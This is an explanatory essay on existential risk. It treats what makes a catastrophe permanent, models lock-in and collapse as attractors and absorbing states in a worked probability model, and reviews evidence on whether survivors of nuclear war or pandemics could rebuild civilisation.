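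They also argue that genocide can meet Bostrom's own definition. Its perpetrators try to eliminate some ways of being human for good and to remake humanity according to new rules, which looks like a permanent limit on humanity's potential. They cite the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who observes that Indigenous peoples have already lived through the ecosystem collapse, forced relocation and cultural disintegration that others now fear from climate change.

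In 2002 Bostrom counted genocide as terminal for the people it destroys, citing the fate of several Native American peoples. He never used "endurable" to mean acceptable. It is still useful to have a term that marks whether humankind as a whole could recover, because if "existential" covered every atrocity, people would need another word for disasters that leave nobody able to rebuild.

That answers the charge that the category itself belittles the victims, but it does not excuse everything Bostrom wrote around it. In the 2002 paper he wrote that, from the perspective of humankind as a whole, even the worst catastrophes so far were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". This is a judgement about importance, and his definition doesn't need it. The destruction of a people is also permanent in every useful sense of the word. Nobody can bring back the people or the way of life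 that died with them, and their loss makes humanity's possible futures poorer. But it lacks the scale that Bostrom's definition requires. Such losses fit Aird's category of lasting but non-existential changes, while Bostrom's broader category of endurable disasters tends to obscure them.

Schuster and Woods also object that one could verify an existential catastrophe only after everyone had gone. This is true of extinction, and something similar is true of any loss that counts as permanent only if nobody ever reverses it. But if a loss counts as permanent when it is very unlikely to be reversed, people living under the 1 per cent regime could recognise their situation and collect evidence about it. They could also study earlier genocidal and totalitarian states to learn how such regimes keep power, which is a good reason to read the literature that Schuster and Woods recommend.

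### Stating the reading

For decisions about a technology, the most useful meaning of "permanent" is usually "very unlikely to be reversed, given the evidence available when the decision is made". This meaning doesn't require certainty, and a lucky recovery later wouldn't make the judgment wrong. An assessor who uses it should describe the outcome, say how much value would be lost and by whose standards, estimate the chance of recovery, give the date of that estimate and the evidence for it, and state the threshold for calling the loss existential. An assessor who instead means that people could not feasibly reverse the outcome, or that nobody ever will, should say so.

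For the regime, such a statement might read: "On the evidence available at the takeover, the regime has a 1 per cent chance of ever ending. We value an endless future under it no more than extinction, so the takeover removes 99 per cent of the expected value of humanity's future. We call any lasting loss above 90 per cent existential." A reader who thinks the chance of escape is 20 per cent, or that life under the regime would still be worth a good deal, can then see which number to change and whether the loss still counts as existential.

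## Modelling states of no return as attractors

In the running example, the regime's 1 per cent chance of ending was an assumption. Anyone who assesses a real danger has to derive such a figure from an account of what keeps the world in the bad state and what could move it out. Dynamical systems theory, the mathematical study of how things change over time according to a rule, provides terms for describing this, and a toy example is enough to explain the main ones.

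### A ball in a landscape with two valleys

A ball in a landscape with two valleys separated by a ridge illustrates what an attractor is. Thick syrup covers the ground, so the ball, if left alone, creeps downhill and comes to rest at the bottom of one valley or the other instead of rolling back and forth. The bottom of each valley is an attractor. The slopes that lead down to it are its basin of attraction, and the crest of the ridge is the threshold between the two basins.

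A single equation describes this landscape:

dx/dt = x − x³ + h

Here x is the ball's position from left to right, dx/dt is its velocity, and h is the tilt of the whole landscape, which is zero for now. At x = 0.5 the velocity is 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375, so the ball moves right. At x = 1.5 the velocity is −1.875, so the ball moves left. The velocity is zero at the valley bottoms, −1 and 1, and at the ridge between them, 0. The ball could balance on the ridge, but the slightest nudge would carry it away, so the ridge is a resting point but not an attractor.

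If a shove moves the ball from its resting place at 1 to 0.1, it creeps back to 1, but if the shove moves it to −0.1, it carries on to −1. The right-hand valley represents an industrial civilisation, and the left-hand one a world that has lost its industry. A disaster that stops just short of the threshold does damage that people later repair, while a slightly larger one starts a decline that continues by itself after the disaster is over. The ball moves slowly near the ridge (at −0.1 its speed is only about 0.1), so for a while an observer could hardly tell the two cases apart. A point of no return can therefore come long before the harm is visible.

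A gradual change can have the same effect as a shove. If the ball starts at 1 again and the landscape tilts slowly to the left as h becomes negative, the right-hand valley becomes shallower and its bottom shifts from 1 to about 0.58. When h reaches −0.385, the valley vanishes and the ball slides to about −1.15. Returning h to 0 only moves the ball to −1, because the left-hand valley is still there. The ball returns to the right only when h has risen to +0.385 and the left-hand valley has vanished too. Physicists call this dependence on past as well as present conditions hysteresis. Removing the cause of a bad state may therefore not be enough to end it.

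Suppose that small random shocks constantly jostle the ball. Sooner or later, a run of them in the same direction will carry it over the ridge. The average wait grows roughly exponentially with the height of the ridge above the valley floor, divided by the strength of the shocks. Raising this ratio from 5 to 10 multiplies the wait by about e^5, or 148. So if a regime's grip on power worked like the depth of a valley, doubling it could turn a rule of 30 years into one of more than 4,000. A small error in estimating the depth therefore produces a very large error in estimating the duration.

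### Attractors and absorbing states

A large enough disturbance can push a system out of any attractor, so an attractor does not guarantee permanence. In a model with probabilities, an absorbing state does guarantee it, because its escape rate is zero and the system can never leave.

Extinction is the clearest example of a state of no return. "If humanity goes extinct, it stays extinct," as Bostrom wrote in 2009, so the total probability that humanity has died out can only rise with time. (If another intelligent species might evolve and count as a successor, the model needs an extra state for it.) Extinction is also an attractor, because a population too small to find mates or survive a bad winter tends to shrink further. Its basin of attraction therefore includes some worlds in which people are still alive.

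The other candidates for a state of no return all leave people, or at least some other agent, able to act. Survivors of a collapse may rebuild. A world government may split over the succession or lose a civil war, and a society that has given up a technology may take it up again. These conditions may still be strong attractors, with high ridges and weak shocks. To treat one of them as absorbing, an assessor has to argue that its escape rate is zero, or close enough to zero to make no difference over the time humanity could otherwise have had.

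### Who describes the future this way

Bostrom's papers of 2009 and 2013 argue from trajectories and permanence, although readers often associate him with attractors. In 2009 he drew curves of technological development over time and asked which of them could continue indefinitely. The word "attractor" appears in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in the caption to a figure about a hypothetical "wise singleton". He used "singleton" to mean a political structure that is well coordinated internally and has no external opponents, and called it wise if it is patient and pays enough attention to existential risks.

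The figure plots the singleton's capability against time. A species whose capability is below a certain low level, for example because it has too few members, soon dies out. Slightly above that level, the outcome depends on luck. Above a higher threshold, capability almost certainly keeps growing until it is extremely high. Bostrom wrote in the caption, "In this picture, there are two attractors: extinction and astronomical capability." He placed a singleton above the higher threshold if, without intelligent opposition, it could go on to settle and rebuild a large part of the accessible universe.

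He thought this threshold was quite low. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, gives humanity's own level of intelligence as an example of what would be enough. Bostrom suggested that people with stone axes and fire may have passed the threshold 20,000 years ago, although no singleton could have formed then. A wise singleton with today's technology could go slowly, since natural disasters are unlikely to destroy humanity in the time it would need. It could postpone dangerous inventions, improve education and collective decision-making, and review its options thoroughly before each step.

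Humanity is neither a singleton nor wise in this sense, so the figure is not a forecast for the actual world. Its vertical axis measures capability rather than value. A tyrant with complete control of the universe's resources would be at the upper attractor, and that could still be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. The figure therefore helps in judging whether humanity would survive and grow powerful, but not whether the outcome would be good.

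Another of Bostrom's figures, in the 2013 paper, comes closer to showing what humanity lacks. It represents the state of the world as a point in a space with three dimensions: technology, insight into how to use it, and coordination. The most desirable region may be the one where all three are very high, but increasing any one of them may not always be an improvement, because the order may matter. A world that acquires powerful weapons before it can coordinate might never reach that region, even if it would have been safe with both. The wise singleton is in effect a civilisation that has made progress in insight and coordination first.

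Bostrom illustrated the point with a rocket. A rocket is in a fairly sustainable state on the launch pad or coasting through space, but not in mid-air, where it will soon run out of fuel. If the crew throttled back to hover, the rocket would stay in place for longer but still crash when the fuel ran out. They would do better to burn fuel faster and escape the Earth's gravity. Bostrom compared humanity to the rocket in mid-air and concluded that it should look for a sustainable trajectory instead of a sustainable state.

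In terms of the ball, Bostrom was claiming that today's condition is not a valley. The analogy supports that claim only to the extent that the present really is transitory. It also gives no direct support for faster technological progress because, as Bostrom observed, engineers can calculate the best rate of fuel consumption, but nobody knows how to minimise existential risk.

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill use the term "persistent states" for conditions that tend to last for an extremely long time once the world is in them. They argue that people today may be able to affect which of these states the world enters. The term is broader than "attractor" because a persistent state need not draw the world in from a range of starting points.

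Tobias Baumann's short article *Chaos theory, attractors and longtermism* (2020) makes the most explicit use of the mathematics. It describes civilisation by how much power each value system holds, how far the systems' supporters cooperate and how advanced technology is. A rule then determines how these quantities change from one moment to the next. If they stop changing, civilisation has reached a fixed point, such as extinction, one value system holding all the power, or several coexisting. The quantities might instead follow a loop, known as a limit cycle, so an attractor can also be a pattern of change, such as recurrent collapse.

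People also use "attractor" more loosely. P2P Foundation's *Daniel Schmachtenberger on the Three Civilizational Attractors and the Metacrisis* describes two "failure attractors" towards which growing technological power may push civilisation. One is a catastrophe that spreads from system to system, and the other is a dystopia of total surveillance that people build to prevent the catastrophe. On Schmachtenberger's account, the obvious remedy for each failure makes the other more likely. In the landscape model, today's world would then be on a narrow ridge, where a push away from one valley can send it into the other. That is a substantial claim about both basins, and calling the two outcomes attractors does not establish it.

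The number of attractors is also in dispute. Bostrom once suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations "would over time asymptote to the optimal track", or come ever closer to the best possible course. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper published by the research organisation Forethought, compares this idea to a planet's gravity, which either captures a passing object or lets it escape. If ethics worked like this, a civilisation good enough to achieve 1 per cent of the possible value might go on to achieve 90 per cent, and nearly all futures would be either excellent or almost worthless.

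The paper's main counterexample is an immortal dictator who holds all power. Society could take a great many forms, depending on what the dictator wanted. The dictator might learn what is morally valuable and not care, or might refuse to listen to arguments to avoid a change of heart. Such a world is more like a ball on a flat plain covered in syrup, which stays wherever someone puts it, than a ball that rolls into one of two valleys. The first division of star systems among rival groups might also last if systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, even though nothing made that particular division likely.

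*Beyond Existential Risk* allows for this by defining lock-in as entering "a state, or the basin of attraction of a state", that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave. This definition covers both the valley and the plain, but an assessor still needs to know which one applies, because a world in a valley returns to the bottom after a small shock, while on a plain small shocks add up and the world slowly drifts from where it started unless somebody keeps correcting its position.

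The number of attractors also affects how predictable the distant future is. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney, 2020) uses two simple models to examine the objection that effects on the very distant future may be nearly impossible to predict. Attractors would weaken this objection in some cases. Bostrom gives the example of a traveller whose position is hard to guess after one hour but easy to predict after five, when she will have arrived. If the world is well inside a basin, one can predict where it will end up without knowing the route. Near a ridge between basins, the outcome is much harder to predict, but a small action can make a lasting difference.

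### Why a cycle or a plateau would probably end

A system with finitely many possible states that follows a fixed, deterministic rule must eventually come to rest or start repeating itself. Bostrom mentions this when discussing the ancient idea that history moves in circles. It is of little use for predicting history, because the world has so many possible states that it has had nowhere near enough time to run through them. He based his argument against endless cycles on chance instead.

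Bostrom asks what could make civilisation collapse and recover repeatedly without ever leaving a narrow band of development. The explanation requires a finely adjusted mechanism, like a thermostat, that pushes civilisation down when it rises too far and lets it recover when it falls. If the cause were an accident that affected only some civilisations, or something that an advanced civilisation had a realistic chance of overcoming, one of them would eventually escape the cycle. The collapses must also be limited enough that none of them kills everyone.

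If there is any chance in each cycle of breaking out, either upwards to a posthuman level or downwards to extinction, the chance that the pattern is still continuing shrinks with every repetition. With a 10 per cent chance of breakout per cycle, the chance that the pattern lasts beyond 50 cycles is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 per cent. If each cycle takes 10,000 years and the Earth remains habitable for another billion years, there is time for 100,000 cycles, and a breakout chance as small as about 1 in 144,000 per cycle would give even odds that the pattern ends.

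The argument has an exception, which Bostrom states. The pattern can last for ever if the chance of breakout falls to zero quickly enough. Write p₁ for the chance of breakout in the first cycle, p₂ for the chance in the second, and so on. The share of paths that survive n cycles is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If none of the chances is 1, this product has a limit above zero exactly when the infinite sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite. The sum can be infinite even if the chances fall steadily towards zero, as the middle row of this table shows.

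| Chance of breakout | Still cycling after 10 cycles | After 50 cycles | With unlimited time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent in every cycle | 35 per cent | 0.5 per cent | 0 |
| 10 per cent divided by the number of the cycle | 74 per cent | 63 per cent | 0 |
| 10 per cent at first, then half as much each time | 81 per cent | 81 per cent | 81 per cent |

The pattern in the middle row is certain to end eventually, yet nearly a quarter of the paths would still be cycling after a million cycles. A pattern that ends with probability one could still outlast the Sun, because that probability applies to unlimited time.

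Each new civilisation might find it harder to break out upwards if its predecessors had used up the most accessible fuels and ores. But for the cycle to last forever, the chance of breaking out downwards, into extinction, would also have to fall. Weak civilisations might be less able to destroy themselves, but they would still face eruptions, impacts and epidemics, and even a small constant risk of extinction is enough to end the cycle eventually. An eternal cycle is therefore very implausible. The breakout argument alone does not refute the weaker hypothesis that the cycle lasts for most of the time available. It also does not show which exit is more likely, and a cycle that ends in extinction is still a catastrophe under Bostrom's classification.

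Bostrom thought a plateau might last somewhat longer than a cycle, because a plateau is compatible with complete stasis. He imagined a very stable political system that used surveillance and control of the population to preserve the status quo. He still thought a permanent plateau unlikely. In the same paper he proposed the technological completion conjecture: if scientific and technological work does not effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If the conjecture is true, a plateau below technological maturity can last only if that work effectively stops.

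Difficulty alone would not stop humanity from reaching a posthuman condition. A route with many hard but separately manageable steps takes a long time, but Bostrom was not concerned with how long. An insurmountable barrier would have to be something like the need to build a machine so complex and intolerant of errors that nobody could build it by trial and error or test its parts one at a time. It would also have to block every route to a posthuman condition, including biotechnology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence.

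Humanity might instead decide to stop developing technology. One would then have to explain how enough people came to want this, how they enforced the decision in every country and against every underground group, and how the policy survived for tens of thousands of years. Bostrom adds that tools strong enough to enforce a permanent ban, such as worldwide mind control, might change human life so much that the result would no longer be a plateau in the human condition. This makes a low-technology plateau less likely, but a high-technology lock-in remains possible and could be just as bad.

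### A model with five states

A small model that combines these ideas lets us calculate where the world ends up. Its five states are today's condition, collapse, bad lock-in, extinction and safe maturity (technological maturity with good long-term prospects).

 The rates below are invented, and each is a probability per century.

| From | To today's condition | To collapse | To bad lock-in | To extinction | To safe maturity |
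|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's condition | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Collapse | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

The other states are absorbing for now. After one century, the world has a 10 per cent chance of being in safe maturity and an 80 per cent chance of being where it began. After two centuries, the chance of safe maturity is 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.18. One could carry on like this, but there is a quicker way to find the final shares. Let m be the chance of eventually reaching maturity from today's condition, and c the chance of eventually reaching it from collapse. Each equals the average of the chances from wherever the world goes next:

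m = 0.10 + 0.80m + 0.05c

c = 0.50m + 0.45c

The second equation gives c = 0.909m. Putting this into the first gives m = 0.647 and c = 0.588. The same method works for the other outcomes.

| Starting point | Safe maturity | Bad lock-in | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's condition | 64.7 per cent | 19.4 per cent | 15.9 per cent |
| Collapse | 58.8 per cent | 17.6 per cent | 23.5 per cent |

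Paths starting from today's condition take about 700 years on average to reach one of the absorbing states. After 1,000 years, about 22 per cent of the paths have still not reached one.

A collapse that might kill billions of people thus lowers the chance of safe maturity by only about 6 percentage points. If maturity is worth 100 and the other two outcomes are worth 0, the expected value of the future falls from 64.7 to 58.8, a loss of 9 per cent. That is far below a threshold of 50 or 90 per cent, so in this model a collapse is a global catastrophe but not an existential one. A lock-in reduces the expected value from 64.7 to 0, even if nobody dies.

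The result for collapse depends on the ratio between the chance of recovery per century, r, and the chance of extinction per century, e. Survivors eventually recover with probability r/(r + e), which is 91 per cent if r = 0.50 and e = 0.05. If both rates were a hundred times lower, the average collapse would last about 18,000 years, but the chance of recovery would be the same. For a collapse to remove more than 90 per cent of the expected value, extinction would have to be more than nine times as likely per century as recovery. Evidence about how survivors might rebuild is therefore most useful for estimating this ratio.

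### When a lock-in can end

Suppose the bad lock-in is only a strong attractor, with a 1 per cent chance each century of ending and returning the world to today's condition. It then lasts 10,000 years on average, and with unlimited time every path eventually leaves it for good. The share of paths that end in safe maturity rises from 64.7 to 80.3 per cent. The share that end in extinction also rises, from 15.9 to 19.7 per cent, because a world that leaves the lock-in faces all the original dangers again.

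The long-run outcome depends on how the lock-in ends as well as whether it does. A regime could end because a disaster kills everyone under it, which would leave humanity no second chance. If half of the endings led to extinction instead of a return to today's condition, the final share of safe maturity would be 71.7 per cent.

A leaky lock-in lasting 10,000 years on average would be effectively permanent for the people living under it. It would span about 400 generations, and there would be a 90 per cent chance that it had not ended after 1,000 years. But Bostrom has remarked that even a delay of several million years is brief compared with humanity's whole possible future, and 10,000 years is only 0.001 per cent of a billion years. By that standard the leaky lock-in, though terrible for those who suffer it, is mainly a delay with some added risk of extinction.

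Whether a lock-in is existential in Bostrom's sense can therefore depend on escape rates far too low for anyone to observe.

| Chance of ending per century | Average duration | Still in place after 10,000 years | After 1 million years | After 1 billion years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 years | 37 per cent | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 million years | 99 per cent | 37 per cent | almost 0 |
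| 1 in 10 million | 1 billion years | over 99.99 per cent | 99.9 per cent | 37 per cent |

A regime has even odds of lasting a billion years only if its chance of ending is below about 7 in 100 million per century. No record of past governments could establish such a figure. Someone who predicts a lock-in this long needs an argument that the usual causes of change, such as death, rebellion, rivalry and error, would no longer operate.

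The table also shows that the final shares can mislead. With unlimited time, the share of safe maturity is 80.3 per cent for every escape rate above zero, even 1 in 10 million. But at that rate the world might well stay locked in until the Earth was no longer habitable. An assessor should therefore state a time limit and ask how much of the future would be left after an escape.

### Limits of the model

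The rates in the model are constant, which is unrealistic because new technology can make a disaster more likely in one century and less likely in the next. Treating safe maturity as absorbing also assumes that risk falls to zero once it is reached. Bostrom allowed that a posthuman civilisation might revert to a human condition, though he thought the annual chance might decline. If even a small constant risk of extinction remained after maturity, every path in the model would eventually lead to extinction, and the final shares would not reflect how long or how well people had lived before then.

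The model is also memoryless, so a world that has recovered from a collapse faces the same chances as one that never collapsed, even if its people have learned from the disaster or used up the easily mined coal. Adding states such as "recovered with depleted resources" can fix this, but each new state needs its own rates, and nobody has good estimates even for the original ones. Having few states also hides differences in severity, because a collapse that leaves half the world's universities standing counts the same as one that leaves scattered bands of foragers.

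Averaging uncertain rates before running the model is a less obvious error. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that a lock-in would have a 1 per cent chance of ending per century and that it would never end. Running the model once with each rate and averaging the results correctly gives a final share of safe maturity of 72.5 per cent. Running it once with the average rate, 0.5 per cent, gives 80.3 per cent, because the average rate excludes the most important possibility, that the lock-in never ends.

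A deeper doubt is whether society has anything like the landscape. Every equation in this section assumes valleys or fixed transition rates. Baumann points out that convergence is not guaranteed. An attractor draws in a system from many starting points, but the world has only one starting point, which may not be in any basin. One could argue that civilisation will probably reach some stable state over millions of years, because stable states last and others do not. Baumann compares this with biological evolution, which has not settled into a fixed set of species after billions of years, although some species have changed very little.

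There is little historical evidence for testing the model. Researchers can look for the warning signals that some systems give as they approach a threshold, but those signals help show whether a particular system is about to tip, not how long civilisation would stay in its new state. The historical collapses that Bostrom considered were all local, and other advanced societies survived. Nobody has observed a global collapse, so researchers cannot calculate from past cases how often people recover. The 0.50 in the model has to come from indirect evidence, such as what survivors would still know, what they could grow and what they could mine.

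## Testing whether civilisation could recover from a collapse

Such indirect evidence matters most for nuclear war and severe pandemics, because either might bring down civilisation everywhere and still leave people alive. Bostrom has never thought it likely that the survivors would fail to rebuild. In 2002 he wrote that it was not completely certain that civilisation would arise again after a collapse, but he judged a crunch much less probable than a bang. By 2009 he could hardly think of a plausible way for civilisation to collapse and never recover. According to the forum post *Irrecoverable collapse*, other writers on existential risk have often shared Parfit's assumption that 1 per cent of humanity would be enough to rebuild. Bostrom's 2013 paper nevertheless suggests that recovery might fail if critical resources were lost for good, if the human gene pool degenerated irreversibly, or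 if tiny groups learned how to bring down any civilisation and nobody could erase the knowledge.

Historians usually use "collapse" to mean something milder than a worldwide breakdown. Roman, in *Theories and Models*, cites the anthropologist Joseph Tainter, who defined it as a rapid and significant loss of a society's established socio-political complexity. An empire can collapse in this sense while most of its subjects go on farming. In a long 2020 analysis of collapse and extinction, Luisa Rodriguez defined the collapse of civilisation as nearly all of the world's industrial farming, water supply, power, transport, telecommunications and effective government stopping at once for more than six months.

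### How many people would be left

In a large nuclear war, hunger could kill more people than the explosions. Smoke from burning cities, factories and oilfields would rise into the upper atmosphere and dim sunlight for years, causing crops to fail over much of the world. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) report an estimate by Xia and colleagues that over 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and over 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States. They also report that Reisner and colleagues expect the fires to produce and spread less soot, with less severe results. This dispute matters more for estimating deaths than for estimating the chance of extinction, since 5 billion deaths would still leave about 3 billion people alive.

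According to the models Rodriguez cites, a war between Russia and the United States would lower temperatures by 10 to 30°C in the Northern Hemisphere, but by only 5 to 10°C in the Southern Hemisphere and near the equator. She expected some farming to remain possible in Australia and New Zealand, and perhaps in South America and Central Africa. The known causes of extreme cooling would last one to ten years.

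*Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* (2022) examines whether people could still produce a balanced diet after a nuclear war that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere. The answer depends on how many cities burn, how much of the smoke rises high enough to stay aloft, and how well industry, energy supplies and trade keep working. Nobody has data from a real nuclear winter, so all of these inputs come from models or guesses.

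*Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* (2023) considers New Zealand after a war, both without a nuclear winter and with several levels of soot. It assumes that all trade stops, even with Australia, and leaves out the milk powder and frozen meat awaiting export, which is sensible for a worst case. A single country matters so much to the larger question because, if New Zealand could feed itself and keep its government, recovery would start from a working state with schools and workshops, although one short of imported fuel and spare parts. By Rodriguez's definition, civilisation might not have collapsed.

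A pandemic would leave buildings, machines and libraries intact. The 1918 influenza killed between 1 and 5 per cent of the world's population, and the Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans, or about a tenth of humanity. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate that epidemics after the arrival of Europeans killed 90 per cent of the indigenous population of the Americas. Even so, they know of no credible account of how a natural disease could be the main cause of human extinction. Such a disease would have to reach almost everyone and kill or sterilise almost everyone it reached.

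An engineered disease could be worse. The same review describes work by Gopal and colleagues, who consider a "wildfire" pandemic that disrupts food, water, power and policing, and a "stealth" pandemic that spreads to most of humanity before anyone falls ill. Millett and Snyder-Beattie called the likelihood of extinction from a biological weapon extremely low, while Ord put the risk from engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30 for the coming century.

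### Whether the survivors would die out

Rodriguez started from the number of dead and asked whether the rest would die out within about a generation.

| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Rodriguez's judgement of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90 per cent | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure and severe cooling | Very unlikely |
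| 99.99 per cent | 800,000 | Ruined infrastructure and severe cooling | Fairly unlikely |

She thought extinction would become more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, even without damage to infrastructure or the climate.

These judgements depend partly on the minimum viable population, the smallest group with enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth. Rodriguez put it at 100 to 1,000 people with a reasonable balance of the sexes. A smaller group might still survive, but inherited diseases would become more common. She cites the 10 million Ashkenazi Jews alive today, who descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several inherited diseases, but their population still grew rapidly. A small founding population therefore need not suffer enough genetic decline to prevent recovery.

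In 2002 Bostrom considered a slower genetic decline. He wrote that in some places people with more intellectual achievements seemed to have fewer children, and that if this went on for long enough, there might be too few talented people to sustain an advanced society. He doubted that it would matter, because IQ scores had risen over the past century, parents might soon be able to choose their children's genes, and natural evolution is very slow. After a collapse, people would have no genetic engineering and might have thousands of years to evolve, so part of his reply would no longer apply. But the worry itself has little support, because a correlation between achievement and family size does not establish a genetic trend, and there is no particular reason to expect the same correlation among subsistence farmers.

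The survivors' best protection would be living in many separate places. Rodriguez illustrated this with 8 million survivors divided into equal groups, each with a 99 per cent chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99 raised to the power of the number of groups.

| Size of each group | Number of groups | Chance that every group dies out |
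|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8,000 | Almost 0 |
| 10,000 | 800 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 80 | 45 per cent |
| 1 million | 8 | 92 per cent |

Anyone who expects extinction must therefore believe that even very large groups would almost certainly fail. Rodriguez did not find it plausible that, out of 100,000 people, there was a 99 per cent chance that virtually none would overcome the obstacles.

The weak point is independence, as she acknowledged. Let q be the chance of a single cause that kills every group at once. If each of n groups otherwise dies out with probability p, the chance of extinction is

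q + (1 − q) × pⁿ

With 800 groups and a q of 5 per cent, the chance of extinction is about 5 per cent instead of 0.03 per cent, and dividing people into more groups hardly lowers it. So an assessor learns more by looking for dangers that could reach everyone than by refining the odds for a typical group. Rodriguez was most concerned about survivors being confined to one region, such as part of Australia, where a single drought, epidemic or attack could reach them all.

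Very small groups might not last unless they found others. Rodriguez calculated that if 800,000 people were scattered evenly in bands of ten, a band would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. Her calculation ignored mountains and oceans, but she expected people to converge on rivers, roads and cities, light signal fires, and use radios and cars while the fuel lasted. The greater danger was that groups might avoid one another for fear of infection. She thought it extremely unlikely that thousands of groups would all do so for a generation.

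Food would be the immediate problem. Rodriguez estimated that existing stocks would feed billions of people for several months to a year, and that many would die in violent competition for them. A few hundred million people might live on the stocks for up to a decade or more. With 800,000 survivors, even the scarcest supplies would in theory last 50 years, so food would spoil before it ran out. This "grace period" would give people time to learn to farm, fish and hunt. Without industrial methods, the Earth could support perhaps 10 million hunter-gatherers, or up to 3 billion skilled farmers eating mostly plants.

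City dwellers might not learn survival techniques fast enough. Rodriguez considered European expeditions whose members starved in places where local people lived well, such as Franklin's in the Arctic and Burke and Wills's in Australia. The explorers were fit and well supplied but lacked local knowledge. She then looked for the missing techniques in a popular survival handbook and found almost all of them, or close substitutes. Readers might still not master them in time, so the stronger evidence that people could survive is that between 1 and 2 billion already live by subsistence farming.

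Radiation would kill many more people but probably not everyone. A 1983 study estimated that a 10,000-megaton nuclear war would spread lethal fallout over about 30 per cent of the Northern Hemisphere's land. Rodriguez put the present Russian and American arsenals at about 2,500 megatons and scaled the affected area down to 7.5 per cent. Abandoned nuclear power stations might also melt down, but large areas, including most of Australia, are far from any reactor.

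All these estimates are rough. Rodriguez spent only a few hours on most of the questions, described some of her sources as particularly poor and called the analysis a first step. Few people have tried to do better. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* notes that no university has a department for the subject, and that governments have little incentive to plan for a future in which their countries may not exist. An error in any single number would still probably not change her conclusion, because 800,000 is 800 times the upper estimate of the minimum viable population. But her conclusion covers only extinction soon after the collapse, and she left open whether the survivors would ever regain an industrial society.

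### What past recoveries can show

Some recoveries have been quick. Europe's population returned to its earlier level about two centuries after the Black Death, which did little lasting harm to the continent's technology or economy. The atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima in 1945 killed about 140,000 people and damaged or destroyed nine-tenths of the buildings, yet some trains were running within days and the population had recovered within a decade. Rome took far longer, and its population did not exceed its ancient peak of a million until the 1930s.

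None of these cases shows what would happen if every advanced society collapsed at once. The rest of Japan could send engineers, food and materials to Hiroshima. When the western Roman Empire fell, other literate and technically capable societies survived. China reduced the share of its workers in agriculture from about 80 to 25 per cent in only 50 years, largely by using technology and knowledge from countries that had already industrialised. After a global collapse, nobody could offer such help. The death tolls are also too small to settle whether civilisation could recover, since no known collapse has killed more than a fifth of the world's population.

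Jehn (2024), in *How long until recovery after collapse?*, built a rough timetable for recovery from three kinds of evidence. The first stage, from hunting and gathering to established farming, took about 2,000 years in the Near East. As a check, he used work by Riris and colleagues, who combined radiocarbon data from 16 studies to trace populations over the past 30,000 years. Most of the declines they found lasted 100 to 500 years, and the longest lasted 2,000.

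For the next stage, from early farming to a complex pre-industrial state, Jehn used Wand and Hoyer's analysis of 23 regional histories, in which growth typically lasted about 2,500 years. He allowed another 500 years for industrialisation, based on the falling share of people who worked in agriculture. The total for all stages is about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. Survivors who kept their farms and tools would skip the first stage, and a society that preserved pre-industrial institutions might need only the last 500 years.

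Jehn's timetable shows how long recovery would take under good conditions, but not how likely it is. *Homo sapiens* lived without farming for most of its 200,000 years, perhaps because the climate was unsuitable. Complex states then arose independently in several parts of the world, which suggests that the middle stage is fairly easy. Industrialisation arguably began only once, in Britain, and historians still disagree about why it began there.

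The radiocarbon evidence is also limited because it measures population rather than technology, and because a region can regain its population through immigration, which the world as a whole cannot do. Riris and colleagues also found that societies with more frequent declines tended to recover faster. Jehn inferred that modern civilisation might recover more slowly because it has had few such declines.

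### Fuel, metal and knowledge

Resource depletion is the most concrete reason Bostrom gives for why recovery might fail. People extract the best deposits of coal, oil and ores first, so each decade of depletion could make rebuilding harder for a successor society.

The argument is weaker for metals than for fuels because steel, unlike burned coal, can be reused. Jehn observes that survivors could melt down already refined metal, which might be easier than mining ore. Cities and landfills would be rich sources of metal, at least until corrosion and dispersal reduced what people could recover.

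Fuel is the harder problem. A reader who replied to Jehn argued that Britain industrialised because it could exploit vast coal deposits, and that a society without such energy might never industrialise again. The same reader said that today's food system uses about 13 calories of fossil energy for every calorie of food it produces. Without that energy, more people would have to farm, leaving fewer to build machines. Another reader replied that some coal deposits are still easy to reach.

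The chance of recovery depends partly on whether survivors have to industrialise the way Britain did. They could smelt metal with charcoal and drive machines with water or wind, though limited wood might keep production small. They might also know in advance that generators, antibiotics and artificial fertiliser are possible. Bostrom thought that preserved information about our technology could make rebuilding easier. Jehn adds that people sometimes lack an idea long after they have the means to use it, as Europeans did with the wheelbarrow. However, he also imagines survivors who treat the ruins as a warning and choose not to rebuild that kind of civilisation.

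Depletion could therefore slow recovery a great deal, but nobody has shown that it would make recovery impossible. Jehn thought recovery to pre-industrial conditions was likely within a few thousand years if the environment had not been wrecked, but considered anything beyond that quite uncertain. Bostrom was more optimistic in 2009, and the two differ mainly over this last step, which has happened only once in history.

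### A second disaster before recovery

The longer people remain without an advanced civilisation, the more time something else has to drive them extinct. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite work that uses the survival record of the genus *Homo* to put the yearly chance of natural extinction below 1 in 870,000. Over 5,000 years, that comes to less than 0.6 per cent.

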